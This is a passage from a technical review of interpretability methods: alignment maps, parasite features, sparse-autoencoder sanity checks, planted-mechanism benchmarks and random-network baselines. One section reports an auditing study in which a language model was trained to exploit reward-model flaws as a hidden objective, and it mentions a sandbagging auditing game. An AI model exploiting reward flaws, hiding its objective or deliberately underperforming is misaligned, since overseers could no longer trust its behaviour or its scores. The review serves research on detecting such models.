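The most direct reply to the theorem is to forbid the maps it relies on, for example by allowing only rotations. A rotation cannot encode a lookup table, and it also cannot perform the translation between B1, B2 and D1, D2. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the four combinations are the corners of a square. The translation swaps two corners and leaves the other two in place, which no linear map can do.

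Sutter and colleagues also have evidence that favours this restriction, from a task with three pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. A network could combine the middle pair with each of the others using "and", then join the results with "or". It could also join the outer pairs with "or" first, then use a single "and". They trained one network to use each method and tested both causal models on both networks:

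| Method planted in the network | Causal model tested | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands", then "or" | the planted one | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Two "ands", then "or" | the other one | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| "Or", then one "and" | the planted one | 100% | 100% |
| "Or", then one "and" | the other one | about 65% | 100% |

Tests using rotations identify the planted method both times, while tests using flexible maps cannot distinguish the two methods. However, the comparison favours rotations, because the training assigned each variable its own set of neurons, which makes it easy to find with a linear map.

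The restriction assumes that a network stores each variable in a linear subspace, which may not be true of networks that learn freely. In the largest Pythia model, the score with rotations rose roughly as the model's own accuracy rose, which suggests that the linear maps were tracking something real. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say they cannot justify it formally. But the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

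### When a linear map invents a variable

Linear maps can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to an English language model. The neuron registers the gender of a sentence's subject but isn't connected to anything later in the network. Suppose its value is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". The value along another direction in the same layer is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and determines whether the model continues with "is" or "are".

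If we write the gender value first and the number value second, "the man" is (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). We now take the direction halfway between gender and number, (0.71, 0.71), and replace its value for "the man" with its value for "the woman". This adds 2 to both numbers:

(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The number value is now plural, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap turns a difference in gender into a change in number, which makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model itself never connects gender with number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The model uses the number direction all the time, unlike the dormant direction in the copying network.

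Running the model without any swap exposes the parasite in this example. The model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", so a causal model in which women take "are" is wrong. A test that only swaps between subjects of different genders would miss this. The problem also occurs in real models. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found parasite features for subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition.

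### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. The results for the largest Pythia model suggest that complexity is informative, because simpler maps could find the variable as the model learned the task. The eight-layer map fitted the model from the start, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training.

It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Sutter and colleagues point out that research on probes faced the same question and never settled it. Some researchers limited what a probe could memorise, as Hewitt and Liang did with control tasks, and others measured how much information it takes to describe the probe. Any such rule assumes that its measure of simplicity matches the way networks store information. It would also miss a parasite feature that is a single direction,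 because such a feature can be no more complex than a genuine one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a reason to prefer simple algorithms, as distinct from simple maps. People and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions that generalise, so a compact algorithm is more likely to resemble what the network learned.

### Comparing with untrained networks

Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights, as Wu and colleagues did when they studied Alpaca. This check assumes that an untrained network does not implement the algorithm, so any success on it comes from the map. The eight-layer map for Pythia fails this check because it scores about as well before training as after.

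Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a good way to detect a map that is too powerful, but it is less useful for choosing between two causal models that both score much better on the trained network. A parasite feature would probably pass this test too, because an untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably controls the verb.

### New names and new currencies

A lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that did not appear in training, they could no longer align the untrained model, even with flexible maps. The trained model still scored 100% with a flexible map and reasonably high with a rotation. This is the most convincing reply because it separates the two models without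 assuming how either stores information. It also shows that testing on new sentences was not enough when names could repeat.

Geiger, Harding and Icard want an explanation to also predict behaviour on new kinds of input. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows. They cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others used linear maps to find variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would succeed on changed versions of a task, such as the price check with prices in Turkish lira.

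This reply assumes that the new inputs belong to the same task and that the network handles them the same way. A model might compare dollar prices exactly as the label describes but use another method for lira. The label would then be accurate for dollars but too broad. Testing on new inputs also cannot separate labels that translate exactly into each other if the translation holds on those inputs too.

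### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers encountered this problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, then implementing one is trivial. For example, a rock passes through a series of physical states, and we could label them with the successive states of any program.

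David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a physical system implements a computation only if each part of the computation corresponds to a part of the system, and those parts have the right causal relations to each other. Alignment maps already meet these requirements, because they give each variable its own place and the variables respond correctly to interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore read the theorem as a stronger triviality argument, which holds even under the causal requirements meant to block the earlier ones.

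Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, in the minimal sense that we can control the network through the algorithm's variables. But in their view, most of these algorithms explain very little, because they don't help us predict what the network will do next. They also mention that such maps were hard to learn. That is true of the causal model that copies the first object, but Sutter and colleagues found maps for the other models, so difficulty alone won't rule out unhelpful explanations.

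Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone with a practical aim could accept any explanation that predicts or controls the network's behaviour. If understanding requires a single explanation, researchers need stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare interpreting a network to meeting speakers of an unknown language, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's 1960 work on translation. A word that we translate as "cold" might refer to temperature or discomfort, or be metaphorical, and the speakers' behaviour may fit all three. New kinds of interaction can rule out some of these meanings, just as a magnet can distinguish a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one that looks and weighs the same.

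How small the set of passing labels has to be depends on what researchers want to do with the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require finding only the right subspace, even if several related concepts share it. To edit one piece of a model's knowledge, researchers would need to isolate each variable.

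## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

When several labels pass the same causal test, researchers can test the labeling method on a network where they already know the correct label. They can build a known mechanism into a network, or known features into artificial data, and check whether the method finds them. They can also apply the method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned concept the method reports is a false alarm.

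### Planted features in artificial activations

Sparse autoencoders assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data for which this is exactly true. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, with strengths around 1. They then trained four types of autoencoder on the data, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries per input, to match the data.

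When all the directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each entry) recovered almost none. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. All three still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations. The data contained enough information to find the directions, since TopK found them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

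Real concepts are not equally common, so in another version the most frequent direction occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

With these frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all the activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss more than half of the planted features with little effect on its reconstruction score. This matters a lot to someone looking for a rare concept, but little to someone who wants a summary of typical activations.

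The planted features in this experiment were independent, unlike most concepts in language. The researchers also tried a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the planted directions had an average similarity of 0.64 with their closest match in the TopK dictionary, and between 0.31 and 0.44 in the other three dictionaries.

### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Researchers can also use planted features to test whether a benchmark gives better dictionaries higher scores. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in trees so that a narrow feature could be active only when a broader one was. He measured how closely each autoencoder's dictionary matched the planted directions, then checked whether artificial versions of the standard benchmarks ranked the dictionaries in the same order.

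Probing did fairly well. When a classifier could use 16 dictionary features to predict planted features, the rank correlation between its accuracy and the dictionary's true match to the planted features was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the task (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary, made from the planted features, lower than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

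A mediocre dictionary can still get a near-perfect probing score. On single planted features, almost every trained dictionary reached a probing accuracy above 99%, but their average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Tests on artificial activations can show whether a method finds the right units, but not whether it names them correctly. Chanin could not test automatic interpretation on artificial data, because a random direction has no name in English. He also had to leave out the causal benchmark RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

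### A perfect match that never activates

Both of these studies score a dictionary by comparing directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether a feature with the right direction also behaves correctly. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 known features into eight neurons and reconstruct them. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the other ten.

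Bal then trained TopK dictionaries with 128 entries on the eight neurons. For each of the 22 features, he found the entry with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, and counted a similarity of at least 0.90 as a match. He presented each feature on its own to see whether its matched entry activated, and measured how the network's output changed when he removed the entry or set it to a fixed value.

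| | 4 active entries | 13 active entries |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matches that never activated | 2 | 3 |

The abstract gives a much higher 77% for the poorer dictionary. That figure comes from an earlier run and covers the closest entries for all 22 features, including entries too dissimilar to count as matches.

The two failures in the better dictionary had similarities above 0.999, and both involved features that the network had stored in opposite directions. Suppose a network represents praise as (0.6, 0.8, 0) and criticism as (−0.6, −0.8, 0), and a dictionary entry has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A critical text gives this entry a score of −1, which ReLU replaces with zero. The entry's similarity to criticism is 1 if we ignore the sign, but the entry activates only for praise.

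Removing such an entry has no effect on criticism because its value was already zero, but setting it to −1 by hand does produce criticism. Bal found the same pattern in the network for one feature, where removing the matched entry did nothing, but pushing it in the negative direction changed that feature 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. The entry would be useless for detecting the feature but effective for steering towards it if someone set it to a value the encoder never produces.

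Bal concludes that the dictionary learned one entry for each pair of opposite features. However, he checks only the closest entry. With 128 entries for eight neurons, another entry might point the right way with a slightly lower similarity, and then the problem would be the matching rule rather than the dictionary. The results also come from one small network, with a single training run for each dictionary. They show that a matching direction doesn't guarantee a working feature, but not how often a matching direction fails to give one.

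### Programs inside transformers

Researchers can plant a whole computation in a network, not just features. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might report what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One step marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and the next averages the marks up to the current position. For the letters a, x, b, x, the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Because the compiler assigns each intermediate result to a place in the network, researchers know both the correct label and the correct unit.

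Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, because the compiler gives each variable its own place and leaves most other weights at zero. *InterpBench* (2024) aims to be more realistic by providing 86 small transformers that learned their mechanisms in training. It uses a stricter form of interchange intervention training, which also trains the parts outside the planned mechanism not to affect the output.

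The benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a computation. ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time, and keeps those that matter. It identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. The difference between ACDC and a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients was not statistically significant.

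A circuit-finding method can pass this test without naming any concepts, since it only has to report which components matter. *InterpBench* lists networks with planted subspaces as future work. Such networks could be used to test distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders, but the test would probably favour alignment search, because the networks would have been trained on the same kind of swap that the search uses.

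### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted an objective in a full-sized language model. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited flaws it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim rather than separate habits.

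Four teams who didn't know about this training looked for anything concerning in the model. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to bring out unusual behaviour. The fourth team, which did not find it, had no access to the model's weights or training data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same format to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

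This is the most realistic of the tests with a planted answer, but it provides the least evidence about individual labels. The researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, but not which activations represented it. A team could reach the right conclusion from a badly labelled feature if the label led them to the right documents. Because the teams could combine methods, their success is evidence for the methods as a whole and doesn't show how much the autoencoder's labels contributed.

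### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked words.

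In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, so that the word had no consistent representation.

A random network can produce good features because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an input activation is x = Dz, where D is a list of directions and z has only a few non-zero entries, for instance one for each word. Multiplying by random weights W gives

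Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so a sparse autoencoder can still find its entries. This argument covers a single multiplication, but Heap and colleagues used small simulations to show that the structure can also survive a network's non-linear steps, and that those steps may make activations sparser.

One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its label described written documents such as academic and court papers. The label is broadly correct about when the feature activates, but it doesn't show that the network had learned the concept, because the network had never been trained. Another such feature was active on the letters "lat" in both "latimes" and the surname "Dovlatov".

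Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features of random networks remained tied to one or a few words. One feature in the ninth layer of a trained model, for example, was active on phrases about economic development and business. The average score did not reflect this difference, because features for a single word are easy to describe and so also score well.

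The result may also be specific to language, where most words are rare and each already has a meaning. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study that found considerably more meaningful structure when autoencoders were applied to trained networks than to random ones. A chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, isn't visible in any single move, so a random network has no ready-made feature for it.

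### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar control to the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they did the same to the encoder's weights, which largely determine what text activates each feature. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

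Their summary compares the fully trained autoencoder with the best of these controls on each test. The controls reached 0.87 on automatic interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the trained version, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. No single control did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Dictionary | Variation reproduced | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
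|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages the two parts of the RAVEL benchmark, which measure how well an intervention changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others. An intervention that does nothing fails the first part completely and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. The dictionary with random directions scores little higher than that, and only the soft-frozen dictionary scores about as well as the trained one.

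In Llama-3-8B, one of the controls reproduced none of the variation and scored at chance on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary, so in that model the causal editing test hardly distinguishes a working dictionary from a useless one.

The soft-frozen directions are also probably not effectively random. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature's direction, but it can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it, which leaves plenty of room for a learned concept. When they raised the required similarity to the random start to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Fully random directions scored about 0.55. The drop from 0.73 to 0.68 is within the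 variation between runs, but the overall decline suggests that the learned part matters.

The automatic interpretation results have a simpler explanation. This test scores a description of the text that activates a feature, and the encoder determines which text does so. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

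In the probing test, a dictionary with random directions scored within 0.03 of the trained one, and even a random encoder scored much higher than the 0.50 expected from guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some are bound to correlate with a given concept, so finding one that predicts the concept is weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated it.

### Comparing with many random networks

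One random network gives a rough idea of what to expect without learning, and a set of them allows a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance hits.

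The paper reproduces this mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random. Several directions in its activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual significance level, because the analysis tries many layers and directions. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Results that are clearly better than chance but no better than a random network would give are harder to deal with. For example, a probe trained on the random BERT predicts sentiment better than chance, presumably because the activations still carry information about the words.

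Its proposed test applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose a sentiment probe is 84% accurate on a trained model and at least 84% accurate on 2 of 100 random networks. Then p = (2 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.03. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can be enough for a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

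Researchers choose what to randomise based on what they want to rule out. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can fit labels unrelated to the text. Randomising only one block of the network shows whether that block's training matters. Randomly rotating the activations, as Bau and colleagues did for Network Dissection, shows whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions do.

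A low p-value can come from a small difference. If the random networks all scored between 82% and 83%, the trained model's 84% would be statistically significant, although nearly all of the probe's accuracy would have nothing to do with training. Researchers therefore need to report the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false alarms "a low bar". It focuses on a deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. If they all pass its test, the test can't show which is right. In Othello, for example, the labels "white" and "mine" would presumably both do better on the trained network than on random ones. The test is most useful for rejecting a method that finds the same thing in every network, such as the flexible alignment maps that fitted untrained Pythia models.

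### From planted mechanisms to ordinary networks

*InterpBench* describes its networks as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find the circuits in them won't find circuits in the most capable language models either. This is reasonable if the planted mechanism is easier to find in every way that matters to the method, but an artificial test can be harder in some respects.

Korznikov and colleagues' data may be harder in one respect than real activations, although they argue that more realistic data would only make the task more difficult. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so twenty active features together disturb the measurement of another feature by about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45, almost half the strength of a typical active feature. In Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions and the main comparison used 160 active features, the same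 calculation gives 0.26. This comparison is rough because real features aren't random directions, but it means we can't assume that the 8% recovery rate applies to language models.

Success on simplified data carries over to real models even less reliably. TopK was by far the best at finding the planted directions, but TopK dictionaries with frozen parts remained competitive with the fully trained one on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was due to the simplified data. Those data are also made entirely by adding directions together, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a good result on them doesn't show whether a language model stores its concepts that way.

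A failure is therefore most informative when the test satisfies the method's assumptions and another method passes it. For example, the three autoencoders missed equally common features that TopK found, which shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, even under favourable conditions. A success shows that a method can find a certain kind of mechanism, but it supports a label in an ordinary network only to the extent that the network resembles the test network.

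The planted answer also uses imported labels. In the equality task, a researcher might plant one variable for each pair of objects, and a method might instead return the first variable and the final answer, which together carry the same information. The benchmark would count this as a mistake, although the two answers may differ only in description. We can call the planted labels right because someone built the network around them, but that reason doesn't apply to a network that learned the task by itself.

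In language models, the planted part is also only a small part of what there is to find. A model with a hidden objective still has its ordinary knowledge, and nobody knows how it represents most of that. If an audit reports the objective and nine other findings, researchers can confirm the objective but can't tell which of the others are real. Researchers can therefore use the test to measure how often a method misses the planted answer, but not how often its other labels are wrong. Compiled programs don't have this problem because their designers know the whole mechanism, but they are the least like the networks people want to understand.
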